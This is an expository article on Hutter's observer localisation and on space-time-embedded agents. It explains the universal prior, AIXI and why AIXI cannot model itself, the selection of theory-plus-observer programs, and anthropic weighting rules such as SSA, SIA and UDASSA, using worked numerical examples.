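# Observer localisation and space-time-embedded intelligence: how an agent inside its world can model its place in it

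## The standard theory of an agent that predicts its world from outside

Observer localisation and space-time-embedded intelligence are two ideas in the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, both about an agent that is part of the world it tries to predict. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out observer localisation in 2010, arguing that a theory of the whole world must also specify which part of that world a given observer sees. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring set out space-time-embedded intelligence in 2012. In their theory, the agent's code and memory are part of the world's state, and the world carries out the agent's computation. Both ideas revise an older theory that places the agent outside its world, and take most of their tools from that theory.

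Suppose a robot with a video camera has a perfect simulation of its universe and can run it as far ahead as it likes, setting aside whether such a simulation could fit inside the robot. The robot still cannot predict its next camera frame until it knows which of the many cameras in the simulation is its own. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, compared a theory that leaves out the observer's location to a perfect map held by someone who does not know where they are, and proposed adding that location to complete the theory. The problem does not arise in the standard theory, because there the agent predicts only its own camera feed.

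### Observations as strings, theories as programs

The standard theory starts by representing an observer's whole experience as a single string of 0s and 1s that grows with time. For the robot, this string is the binary file that records its camera signal. For a human, Hutter suggests, the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could serve as the string. A whole universe can also be represented as a string, like the data file of a high-resolution 3D film that runs from the big bang to the end of the universe.

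A theory of a string is then a program that prints it. These programs run on a Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine as input, much as one computer can run any software. Once we fix a universal machine U, every finite string of bits is a program for it, though most do nothing useful.

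This gives a way to measure simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s. The shortest program for the random digits has them all written out inside it, so their complexity is about the length of the string.

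The measure depends on the choice of U, but switching machines changes it by at most the length of an interpreter that translates one machine's programs into another's. That interpreter is short between ordinary machines, but it can be very long. For any string, however complex, someone could build a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program, and an interpreter for that machine would in effect have to contain the string. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such machines by requiring a "natural" one, but concede that nobody has rigorously defined the term.

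### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used these ingredients to define a probability for every string. Feed U an endless series of coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips begin with one particular program of n bits is 2 to the power of minus n. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the resulting output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

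The sum runs over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x; the star stands for whatever output follows x. A program is minimal if it would no longer print x without its last bits. Including only minimal programs avoids counting a program again with junk added at its end.

Short programs dominate M, although nobody has built in a preference for them. Rathmanner and Hutter derive the formula by giving equal probability to all programs of a large length L. A program of n bits can be padded to length L in 2^(L − n) ways, all of which behave identically, so a short program has far more versions than a long one. Adding up the probabilities of a program's versions gives exactly its weight in the formula.

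The predicted probability of a next bit is M of the string with that bit added, divided by M of the string so far. The following example shows one full update on a toy machine that has only three programs.

| Program length | Output | Starting weight | Weight after seeing 01 | Share after seeing 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 000000… | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 010101… | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 011011… | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0.2 |

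The first observed bit is 0. All three programs print a 0 there, so nothing changes. The second bit is 1, which rules out the 2-bit program. The other two keep their weights of 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by their total, 5/32, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The program with the larger weight prints a 0 as its third bit and the other prints a 1, so the predictor expects a 0 with probability 0.8. Learning only removes programs that printed a wrong bit, so the remaining two keep the four-to-one ratio they had from the start.

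This is also why the predictions converge. Suppose a program of n bits produces the observations. It is never refuted, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below that program's weight, 2^−n. The total starts at no more than 1 and at least halves each time the predictor gives the bit that actually arrives a probability of one half or less. The predictor can therefore do this at most n times, or 100 times for a 100-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter's version adds up, over all time, the amounts by which the probability given to the actual bit falls short of 1. This sum is at most n ln 2, or about 69 for the 100-bit program.

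A similar bound covers random sources, provided that a program can compute their probabilities. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) states that in this case the predicted probabilities rapidly approach the true ones. These bounds limit the total error but not when the errors occur, so a source that follows a simple pattern for a million steps may still depart from it. They hold only if the true source is among the hypotheses with positive weight, which theorists call the grain of truth condition.

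### Programs that fall silent

Some programs stop printing. Suppose the 5-bit program in the table prints 01 and then stops. The string 01 still has weight 5/32, but its continuation 010 has weight 4/32 and its continuation 011 has weight 0, so the continuations' total is 1/32 less than the weight of 01. In an ordinary probability distribution the two would have to be equal, but a semimeasure allows the probability of a string to be larger than the sum of the probabilities of its continuations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that the semimeasure of a machine's output is a full probability measure only if the machine almost surely keeps writing.

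We can't remove the defective programs beforehand because no algorithm can identify them all. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss what the missing probability might mean. It could be the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would be a chance of death, or it could represent ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death, and I would not infer much about biology from it either.

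The same difficulty limits how well we can compute M. We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a running total once its output begins with x. The total approaches M(x) without exceeding it. But a program that has printed nothing for a million steps might still print x, so we can never tell how close the total is. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach its values from below in this way, even if we can't tell how close the approximation is. M is lower semicomputable but not computable.

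### AIXI: from prediction to action

A predictor only watches. In 2000 Hutter added actions, and the result was AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still call the "theoretical gold standard" for intelligent behaviour. At each time step the agent sends out an action a and receives a percept, which consists of an observation o and a numerical reward r. An environment is now a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. It gets its weight from its length as before, as Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lays down. At step k, AIXI chooses

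$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all environment programs p that would print this exact series of percepts in response to this series of actions. The series includes the past, so programs that contradict the agent's history contribute nothing. The square bracket contains the rewards from the present step k to the final step m of the agent's lifetime. Each of the other sums averages over the percepts that might arrive at one step. Each "max" selects the best action at a later step, given everything the agent will have seen by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action for the present step.

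Suppose the two surviving programs from before, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, are environments with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.3 in both. The right lever gives nothing in the likelier environment and 1 in the other. With one step to go, AIXI pulls the left lever, because 0.3 is more than the 0.2 it expects from the right. With two steps to go, it pulls the right lever first. That pull has an expected reward of 0.2 and reveals which environment is real. The agent can then get 0.3 in the likelier environment or 1 in the other, for an expected reward of 0.44 on the second step. The total is 0.64, compared with 0.6 for pulling left twice. AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, without a separate bonus for curiosity.

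AIXI is optimal on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that other agents can earn more reward in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward across all computable environments under the universal prior. Shane Legg and Hutter based a measure of intelligence on that average.

### Why AIXI has no place in its own hypotheses

No program can compute AIXI, because it needs the weights of all surviving environments, and these are incomputable for the same reason as M. Choosing an action adds a further difficulty. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly equal value, a program may never establish that they are equal,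 even though either action would do. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. With this change and a suitable definition of value over an infinite future, Leike and Hutter obtain a version of AIXI that is limit computable.

A world that contained AIXI would have to compute AIXI's choices as part of its own history, which no program can do. Since AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Genewein and colleagues point out that this also rules out worlds with other AIXI agents. The grain of truth that the convergence argument requires is therefore missing when AIXI is inside its world.

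A real machine would run a computable approximation, which does fit inside a computable world, but the simplest version still cannot consider the world it is in. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that considers only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. To check them all, the agent itself must run for more than t steps per turn, and so must any world that computes the agent. The agent therefore excludes every such world and assigns probability zero to its own existence.

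### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant draw the distinction that the later theories rely on by describing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and no boundary is marked between her and the rest.

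An agent like Alexei is dualistic, meaning that the theory models it as separate from its environment and connected to it only by input and output channels. AIXI is the standard example. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist, since nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. An agent like Emmy is embedded, because she and her decisions are part of the world she predicts and acts on.

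The robot with the perfect simulation is in Emmy's position, and it has to find more than its camera. It must identify its percepts, the events in the simulated world that are its own observations, and its actions, the motor signals that its decisions control. It must also locate its own computation, the physical process that is working out what to do. Events in the world can slow down, alter or stop this process. AIXI is given its percepts and actions already labelled, and its computation does not take place in the world.

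## Why a theory of the world must say where the observer is

Hutter's argument for observer localisation has five steps:

1. All that an observer has to go on is one string of bits, which grows with time.
2. We use a theory to predict the rest of that string, so we should judge the theory by how well it does so.
3. A description of a whole world does not settle what the string will be if the world contains more than one place to observe it from.
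4. Someone who wants predictions must therefore add a description of the observer's place, and this takes some number of bits.
5. Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, should count those bits as well.

We should therefore judge a theory of the world and a description of the observer by their combined length. The third step is the least familiar, because in everyday science the observer's place is so easy to specify that nobody mentions it. Hutter supports this step with the history of cosmology, in which theorists described larger and larger worlds.

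### From the centre of the world to every possible world

A young child believes that it is the centre of the world, always at the coordinates (0, 0, 0). Later it learns that it is one of several billion people. Geocentric astronomy still had the Earth at the centre. Copernicus put the Sun there, making the Earth one planet among several, and modern cosmology made the Sun one star among some 10²². Each change raised a new question, such as why we live on this planet and not another. Astronomers accepted these questions because the larger theories eventually predicted much better. Copernicus's model was simpler than Ptolemy's geocentric one, but it predicted the planets' positions no better until Kepler refined it.

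With multiverse theories, a larger theory can start to predict less than a smaller one it contains. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed a multiverse theory in which every black hole produces a new universe with its own physical properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists, since universes of all kinds do, but nobody can use it to calculate the strength of a force in our universe without knowing which universe is ours. String theory has a similar gap. It needs extra dimensions of space, and physicists must choose a compactification, a way of curling them up. With the right choice, string theory reduces to the standard model of particle physics, the accepted theory of everything except gravity. Hutter judges that without this choice, string theory is in some respects less powerful than the standard model.

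Cosmologists are still working on this problem. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, consider a universe whose regions are in different vacua of string theory, each with its own local physics. Many of these vacua might agree with all our data so far but give different probabilities for our next experiment. The theory provides third-person probabilities, which describe the state of the universe as if from outside. To test it, we need first-person probabilities for what we will see. If the theory predicts many observers who could be us, it doesn't specify which of them we are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same gap earlier in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002), calling it cosmology's "missing link to observation". In a big enough world, someone somewhere makes almost any given observation, so the fact that it occurs is little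 evidence for one theory over another.

In 1997 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took the idea further and proposed a multiverse of every computable universe, which includes ours if ours is computable. Hutter calls this the universal theory of everything and regards it as the "sanity critical point" of the series. An endless run of coin flips goes further still, because it almost surely contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite.

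### Champernowne's number

The last theory in the series, which Hutter calls All-a-Carte, does the same without randomness. Write the natural numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and join them into one string:

1101110010111011110001001…

The decimal version of this string is known as Champernowne's number. A few lines of code can print the string forever. It contains every finite binary string, because putting a 1 in front of any such string gives the binary form of a natural number, and every natural number appears in the sequence. So it contains the history of our universe, if that history is finite, along with every alternative history.

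The string alone is useless for prediction. Suppose an observer has seen 0110 so far. In the long run, the string contains 0110 followed by 0 as often as 0110 followed by 1, and the same is true for any other past. To predict the next bit, the observer must know which copy of 0110 is their own past, and that requires an address in the string.

The address is about as long as the history it points to. A natural number n bits long starts at a position in the string no greater than n times its value, so its address has up to about n + log₂ n bits. For a history of a million bits, that is up to 20 bits longer than the history. A cleverer ordering would not help much, because there are 2ⁿ histories of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to serve as addresses. In any scheme, fewer than one history in a thousand can have an address more than ten bits shorter than itself.

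Our own history may be one of the exceptions, because it seems to follow simple laws, and a short program might compute its address in Champernowne's number. But the address is enough to recover the history, so such a program must in effect contain the laws. To locate our history in the number, we must therefore either write it out in full or supply an ordinary physical theory. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* similarly notes that a program that prints all possible books in order is much simpler than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*.

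### The complete theory and its selection rule

Hutter lists five things that a complete theory has to specify. The first two are the initial conditions, such as the state of the world at the big bang, and the rule by which that state evolves. These go into a universe program q. Then come the observer's location and powers of perception, which go into an observer program s. The fifth is noise, meaning the outcomes of any truly random events. Leaving noise aside for now, the two programs fit together like this:

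$$\mathrm{UTM}(s,\,\mathrm{UTM}(q)) = o$$

UTM is a universal Turing machine. It first runs q, which prints the history of the universe. It then runs s, which can read this history as an extra input and prints the observer's string o. For the robot of the previous section, q prints the data file of the 3D film of the universe, and s follows one camera through the film and prints its signal. To do this, s usually has to do more than copy part of the file. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, points out that an observer program may process the universe's history in any computable way.

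Hutter calls the pair (q, s) a complete theory of everything. If the observer has seen t bits so far, the best pair is

$$(q^*,s^*)=\arg\min_{q,s}\{\,\mathrm{Length}(q)+\mathrm{Length}(s)\;:\;o^{sq}_{1:t}=o^{\mathrm{true}}_{1:t}\,\}$$

The condition after the colon requires the pair to reproduce the observer's past exactly. Among the pairs that do, we choose the one with the smallest total length, and to forecast, we run that pair past bit t. All-a-Carte has one of the shortest universe programs imaginable, but its observer program contains an address so long that the total length is enormous.

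Hutter defends the preference for short programs by assuming that our universe is a random draw from all programs. Unlike Solomonoff's universal prior, which keeps all programs and weights them by length, the rule keeps one and discards the rest. Hutter concedes that discarding programs can go wrong in theory, since they may predict something quite different, and that keeping them all, weighted by length, avoids the problem. Leuenberger does this by giving each complete theory of n bits a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

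### What a location costs

If physics already provides a list of N things in a definite order, picking one of them takes about log₂ N bits. Hutter sorts all stars by their date of creation. There are about 10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each, and he multiplies by three to include earlier generations of stars. The Sun's place in a list of 3 × 10²² stars takes about 75 bits. The Earth's place among eight planets takes 3, and one person's place among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, or 14 bytes. (The population has since passed eight billion, but 33 bits are still enough.)

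For comparison, Hutter guesses that a program for all known physics would fill about ten pages. This would cover the standard model, gravity, their 20 or so measured constants and the mathematics they rely on. Ten pages are about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, so the location adds less than a tenth of one percent. He suspects the shortest program is perhaps only a tenth as long, in which case the location would still add less than one percent.

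| Theory | What its user must add | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | nothing | 0 |
| Geocentric | which person | 33 bits |
| Heliocentric | which planet and person | 36 bits |
| Modern cosmology | which star, planet and person | 111 bits |
| String theory | the same, and a compactification | about what its greater elegance saves |
| Universal multiverse | the same, and a program for our universe | an ordinary physical theory |
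| All-a-Carte | the history itself | the length of the history |

Many people resisted moving the Earth from the centre of the world, but the move required few extra bits. The three steps in the first four rows add 33, 3 and 75 bits, which Hutter considers tiny next to the differences in predictive power. In the last two rows, the user has to supply everything the theory was supposed to provide.

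I trust the comparison more than the figure of 111 bits. The output of a physics program is a record of particles or fields, and an index such as a star's number is useless without code that recognises stars, planets and people in that record. Hutter's count leaves this code out. He mentions that we could give the observer's coordinates in space and time instead. Specifying them to the nearest metre and second within the observable universe takes about 330 bits, but the observer program must still follow the observer around and turn the surrounding physics into a signal. We don't know how long such a program would be, but even if locating the observer took a hundred times 111 bits, that would still be much less than the 160,000 bits for physics.

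### The Earth or the Sun at the centre

The rule can also compare theories that cover only a part of the world. Hutter takes all the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the observations, ignores everything else, and compares a geocentric pair (q^G, s^G) with a heliocentric pair (q^H, s^H). The tables record where the planets appear in the sky as seen from Earth. The geocentric universe program produces these positions almost directly, so its observer program is simple. The heliocentric observer program has to convert Sun-centred positions into the view from a moving Earth. If both pairs fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one is better exactly when

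$$\mathrm{Length}(q^G)-\mathrm{Length}(q^H) \;>\; \mathrm{Length}(s^H)-\mathrm{Length}(s^G)$$

The left side is the number of bits saved by a simpler model of the planets, and the right side is the number needed to describe the conversion. If the simpler model saved 2,000 bits and the conversion took 500, the heliocentric pair would be 1,500 bits shorter. These figures are made up, and Hutter does not give real ones. His verdict is still plausible, because the Ptolemaic system needed many separately fitted parameters, while the conversion uses the same geometry for every planet.

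Neither model fitted perfectly. Hutter handles errors by adding a table b that lists every bit the theory gets wrong or leaves open, and minimises Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s). An inaccurate theory needs a long table, which counts against the geocentric model once Kepler's ellipses are available. Observations that neither theory predicts, such as the positions of cars, take up equal space in both tables, so they do not affect the comparison. If two theories make the same predictions, their tables are identical and the comparison depends only on the lengths of the programs.

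### The universal multiverse with an address

The universal multiverse contains every computable universe, so it should be possible to recover an ordinary theory from it. Hutter works out how. Imagine a grid with one row for each program, in which the row contains the universe that the program prints. A single program q̌ generates the whole grid. It can't finish the first row before it starts the second, because rows can be infinite, so it moves through the grid in diagonal zigzags and reaches every square after a finite number of steps. (Some programs never fill in all their squares. Hutter marks those as undefined.)

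Now take any ordinary complete theory (q, s). We can turn it into a theory based on the multiverse by using q̌ as the universe program and building a new observer program š from three parts: a short routine r, a copy of q and a copy of s. The routine uses q to find the right row, collects that row's bits from the zigzag and passes them to s. The output is the same string o as before, and the lengths satisfy

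$$\mathrm{Length}(\check q)+\mathrm{Length}(\check s)=\mathrm{Length}(q)+\mathrm{Length}(s)+O(1)$$

O(1) is a constant that does not depend on q or s. It covers the program for the grid and the routine that finds a row. So the universal multiverse with an address is nearly as good as the best ordinary theory, whatever that turns out to be, and never better by more than a constant. Physicists would save no work by adopting it, because the address contains a full copy of the physics they were looking for.

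Hutter sees a philosophical advantage in the universal multiverse because it is a safer bet than any particular theory. No observation can refute it as long as the world is computable, since it makes no predictions of its own. Hutter repeated the general argument in a chapter, *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (2011), and in a 2018 talk of the same title at the Perimeter Institute. Both abstracts claim that including the observer's location is necessary and sufficient to prevent a theory of everything from becoming a "theory of nothing". This seems right for predictions, but it doesn't settle whether the other universes exist, because in this construction they add a few bits to the total and change none of the predictions.

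### Chance and the digits of π

So far a theory had to reproduce the past exactly. Quantum theory gives only probabilities, so Hutter extends the rule. The universe program now computes a probability Q(u) for each possible history u, and the observer program computes S(o|u), the probability of observing o in that history. Together they give o the probability P(o) = Σ S(o|u) Q(u), where the sum runs over all histories. The quantity to minimise is

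$$\mathrm{Length}(Q)+\mathrm{Length}(S)+\left|\log_2 P(o^{\mathrm{true}}_{1:t})\right|$$

The last term is the number of bits we need to write down what happened, using the best code for the theory's probabilities. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. This term represents noise, one of the five ingredients in the list.

Hutter's example is the string 11001001000011111101…, which looks random. One theory treats it as fair coin flips. Its program is very short, but the theory gives t observed bits a probability of 2⁻ᵗ, so its last term is t. The other theory, which is correct, is that the bits are the binary digits of π. Its program is longer, but it predicts every bit with certainty, so its last term is zero. If the π program were 300 bits longer, the coin-flip theory would have the smaller total for the first 300 bits, and the π theory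 would have the smaller total after that.

If quantum events are truly random, an observer who records them needs new bits for every outcome, and over a lifetime these will far exceed the 160,000 bits for the laws. These extra bits don't affect the choice between two theories that give the same probabilities, because both need the same number. A theory that predicted the outcomes would be strongly preferred because it would need far fewer bits, just as the digits of π need far fewer than a sequence of coin flips. Hutter mentions Schmidhuber's suggestion that a small program generates all apparent randomness, but nobody has found such a program.

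The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics moves the bits that specify random outcomes from the universe program to the observer program. On this view every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the universe program needs no random bits, but the observer program must specify the observer's branch. That takes about one bit for every event with two equally likely outcomes. The figure of 111 bits therefore covers only the observer's location within a single branch.

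### An observer program that ignores the universe

The formula does not require the observer program to read the universe's history. The program could contain a table of all past observations and print them. Combined with any trivial universe program, it reproduces the past perfectly, so it is a candidate under the selection rule.

The table ends up longer than the physical theory. A camera that produces a million bits per second fills a table of 160,000 bits in 0.16 seconds. Ordinary compression would shrink the table, but it would still grow with everything new that the camera records, while the physical theory grows only with random outcomes that the laws don't determine. The table also contains nothing about the future. After the last stored bit, the program might stop or print zeros forever, and the past gives no reason to expect either.

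Leuenberger applies the same comparison to a human brain, whose memory capacity he puts at a petabyte or more. A brain state assembled at random would take about that much data to describe. He argues that the state of a brain that really existed takes orders of magnitude less, because we can describe it by giving the laws of physics and the brain's location. He assumes that physics is deterministic. Otherwise, the description would also have to include every random event that left a trace in the brain.

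A second kind of observer program causes more trouble. Given a good pair (q, s), we can write a new observer program that contains copies of both. It runs q internally, passes the result to s and ignores the output of the official universe program, which can now be trivial. The new pair makes the same predictions as the original forever, and its total length differs by at most a constant. We can therefore use the rule to predict what we will observe, but it hardly settles how much of the theory belongs to the world and how much to the observer.

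This weakens Hutter's tentative suggestion that a non-trivial q in the best pair might be evidence for an objective reality. Only a few bits of connecting code would decide whether the physics ends up in q or s. The case for a separate world would be stronger if we had to explain several observers' strings, because they could share one copy of q. But Hutter's first premise gives each observer only one string, in which other people appear as part of the data.

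The physicist Markus Müller leaves out the universe program on purpose. His *Law without law* (2017) starts from the observer's state, written as a bit string, and postulates that a form of Solomonoff's prediction gives the objective chances of the next state. He assumes no external world but derives the appearance of one. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) states the result for any computable, probabilistic world and any computable "pointer" that tracks one string inside it. If the shortest program for the resulting probabilities of that string has K bits, then with a chance of at least 2⁻ᴷ, what happens to the observer will in the long run match what happens to the string in that world. Simple worlds that are easy to point into are therefore the most likely, much as in Hutter's rule.

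Their paper is a structured debate in which McQueen, a philosopher, defends the existence of an external world. He objects that without such a world, nothing connects one momentary state to the next as states of the same self, so it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. Müller replies that physicists also use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. I don't think the mathematics can settle this, since both sides can accept the same predictions. Hutter explicitly assumes that an objective world exists.

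### Experience as one string, the world as a program

Hutter also assumes that an observer's experience is a single binary string. This is accurate for a robot that stores its camera signal. People forget, so he suggests either recording their nerve signals from birth or allowing for uncertain observations. McQueen and Müller make a similar simplification in their mathematical model, whose agent "fundamentally never forgets anything", and acknowledge that it is only approximately correct in some scenarios.

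It is also unclear which string to use. Leuenberger describes a person whose visual cortex is damaged. The signals in the optic nerve are unchanged but the experience is different, so the nerve signals alone cannot be the experience. He uses the states of the whole brain instead. How we encode these states matters less. McQueen and Müller note that swapping every 0 and 1 changes none of their predictions, and neither does any other reversible, computable recoding that preserves how each string grows into the next. But this doesn't determine which parts of a person the string should include.

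The next assumptions are that the world is computable and that the observer is a computable process within it. Established physics describes space as continuous, and Hutter shows how a string could still capture such a world. The string has one bit for each point with rational coordinates in space and time, which is 1 if a particle occupies the point and 0 otherwise. This encoding does not give us a program that prints the string, and most infinite strings have no such program. Assuming a computable world also excludes any world that contains AIXI, which is incomputable. No algorithm can reliably find the shortest pair, for the same reason that none can compute the universal prior.

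All these lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. Theorists tend not to worry about this because, as McQueen and Müller explain, the choice stops mattering with enough data. Switching machines changes the universal prior of a string by at most a fixed factor, however long the string is. The probabilities that two ordinary hypotheses assign to the same data can differ by far more. For example, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to produce 1,000 heads in a row.

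That reassurance does not cover theories that make the same predictions. More data will never separate them, so we can only compare their program lengths, and a different machine can reverse the result. This is true when we compare the standard model plus gravity with a version of string theory that reproduces it, or an ordinary theory with the universal multiverse plus an address. The number of bits needed to specify a location also depends on the machine. Someone could put us back at the centre, like the child at (0, 0, 0), by building a machine on which the shortest observer program points to the Sun by default. The 75 bits for finding our star would then be part of the machine's design and would not count towards the program's length.

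*Why Occam's Razor* starts from all infinite bit strings, which are equally likely, and treats the observer as a function that reads them. This removes the need to choose a universal machine to generate the universes, but by design it makes the complexity of a world depend on who is observing it.

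## How to weigh the places an observer might be

Hutter's selection rule for pairs (q, s) gives the bits that describe the observer's place the same weight as the bits that describe the physics. It is not obvious why a place that takes more bits to describe should be a less probable place to find oneself, since a house with a long postal address is no less likely to have someone living in it. Hutter defends the preference for short programs with a proof that assumes all programs are equally likely at the start and derives Ockham's razor.

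### The counting proof

Hutter assumes that every computable universe exists and that our place among them is random. Under this universal self-sampling assumption, we are equally likely, before seeing anything, to be in the universe of any program. There are infinitely many programs, so he counts those of up to L bits and then lets L grow. The proof has five steps:

1. Keep only the programs whose output begins with everything observed so far. Suppose the shortest of them has l bits.
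2. Pad that program with junk, as in the derivation of the universal prior. There are about 2^(L − l) ways to do this within L bits, so at least that many programs fit the observations.
3. By a theorem of algorithmic information theory, there are not many more. If a great many long programs printed the same thing, there would also have to be a short one, and the shortest has l bits.
4. Count the programs that print the same past followed by one particular future. If the shortest of these has l′ bits, there are about 2^(L − l′) of them.
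5. Divide the second count by the first. L cancels, and the future has a probability of about 2^−(l′ − l).

Suppose the shortest program that prints our past has 200 bits and then prints a sunrise tomorrow, while the shortest program that prints the same past without a sunrise has 210. With L at 300, about 2¹⁰⁰ programs fit the past, and about 2⁹⁰ of them leave out the sunrise. The future without a sunrise needs 10 more bits, so it is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times less likely. If we raise L to 301, both counts double and the ratio stays the same. For most strings, these counts are right only up to a constant factor, which could be larger than 1,000, so the result is more reliable for gaps of hundreds of bits than for a gap of ten.

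The assumption does not favour short programs. About half of all programs with up to L bits have exactly L bits, so a random draw nearly always gives a long one. The result also does not depend much on drawing all programs with equal probability. Hutter notes that we could instead draw a length from any distribution that falls more slowly than exponentially, and then a program of that length.

This depends on drawing programs rather than histories. If all histories of n bits were equally likely, every future would be equally likely whatever the past had been, and no method of prediction would be better than any other on average. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. Hutter dismisses them because they describe a world of pure noise, and he thinks assuming that the world has some structure is as safe as assuming that logic applies to it. That is a good reason to reject the uniform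 draw over histories, but many distributions besides the draw over programs also favour structure.

### An observer who sees everything

To keep the proof short, Hutter uses a trivial observer program s that copies out the whole universe. The observer then sees everything and only has to determine which universe it is. The proof therefore does not cover two possible places within the same universe, the case observer localisation was meant to handle.

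We can extend the counting to places by randomly drawing programs that print one observer's string. A typical program of this kind consists of a universe program and an observer program, and a place that takes 10 more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. This assumes that random program bits select the place as well as the universe. Hutter says that our location within the universe is random, but that could also mean that every observer, or every cubic metre, is equally likely.

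These choices often give similar weights. Most positions in a list of N observers take about log₂ N bits to specify, so most observers get a weight near 1/N. The weights differ for observers whose positions have short descriptions. Number 2¹⁰⁰ in a very long list is much easier to specify than most of its neighbours, so it gets much more weight, even if nothing about its experience is special.

### Rules that count observers

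Philosophers and cosmologists usually count observers and ignore program lengths. The self-sampling assumption, named by Bostrom, is that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence is evidence for theories with many observers, in proportion to their number.

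The answer can depend on the reference class. Azhar and colleagues repeat an example by the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin. In it, half of all civilisations are large and half are small, nobody knows the size of their own, and each has one astronomer. An astronomer who compares herself with other astronomers assigns a probability of one half to living in a large civilisation. A citizen who compares himself with all citizens assigns a higher probability, because most citizens live in large ones. Both answers are right for the people concerned. But we have no single answer if we don't know whether to compare ourselves with humans, with all intelligent beings or with everything alive. If we compared ourselves with all life on Earth, for example, we would expect to be single-celled, because most organisms are.

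Hutter's sampling avoids this problem because it covers every location, "living or dead", and never has to define an observer.

To compare the rules, suppose two universes are equally probable at the start and each has ten million observers in total. The first contains one copy of you, and the second contains a million copies, all with your memories and present experience.

If the reference class contains only your exact copies, the self-sampling assumption leaves the odds even, since every member of the class has your experience in both universes. If the class contains all ten million observers, the chance that a random member has your experience is one in ten million in the first universe and one in ten in the second, so the odds are a million to one for the second. The self-indication assumption gives odds of a million to one for the second universe with either class, because the size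 of the class cancels out.

A well-known objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between two theories because one predicts vastly more observers and is therefore almost certainly true. Azhar and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, anyone could make a theory probable by adding a huge number of observers to it.

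### UDASSA

The programmer Hal Finney and the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rule that weighs observers by programs. Its name, UDASSA, combines the universal distribution, another name for Solomonoff's prior, with the "absolute self-selection assumption", which tells you to reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all possible ones. An observer-moment is one observer during a brief stretch of time. If the string x describes it completely, its weight is

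$$w(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs that print x and then halt. Many of them generate a universe and pick out x at some address, so they have the same two parts as Hutter's pairs. There is no reference class, because every string gets a weight.

UDASSA's odds for the two universes depend on how densely copies of you fill them. An address to the nearest metre and second in a universe the size of ours takes about 330 bits. Leaving aside the bits needed to specify the physics, each copy of you in a universe that size contributes a weight of about 2⁻³³⁰. If both universes are that size, the one with a million copies gets a million times the weight. If the second universe is instead a million times larger, with one copy in each region the size of ours, each address needs 20 more bits and each copy contributes about 2⁻³⁵⁰. Together the million copies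 then contribute about 2⁻³³⁰, the same as the single copy in the first universe, so the odds are even.

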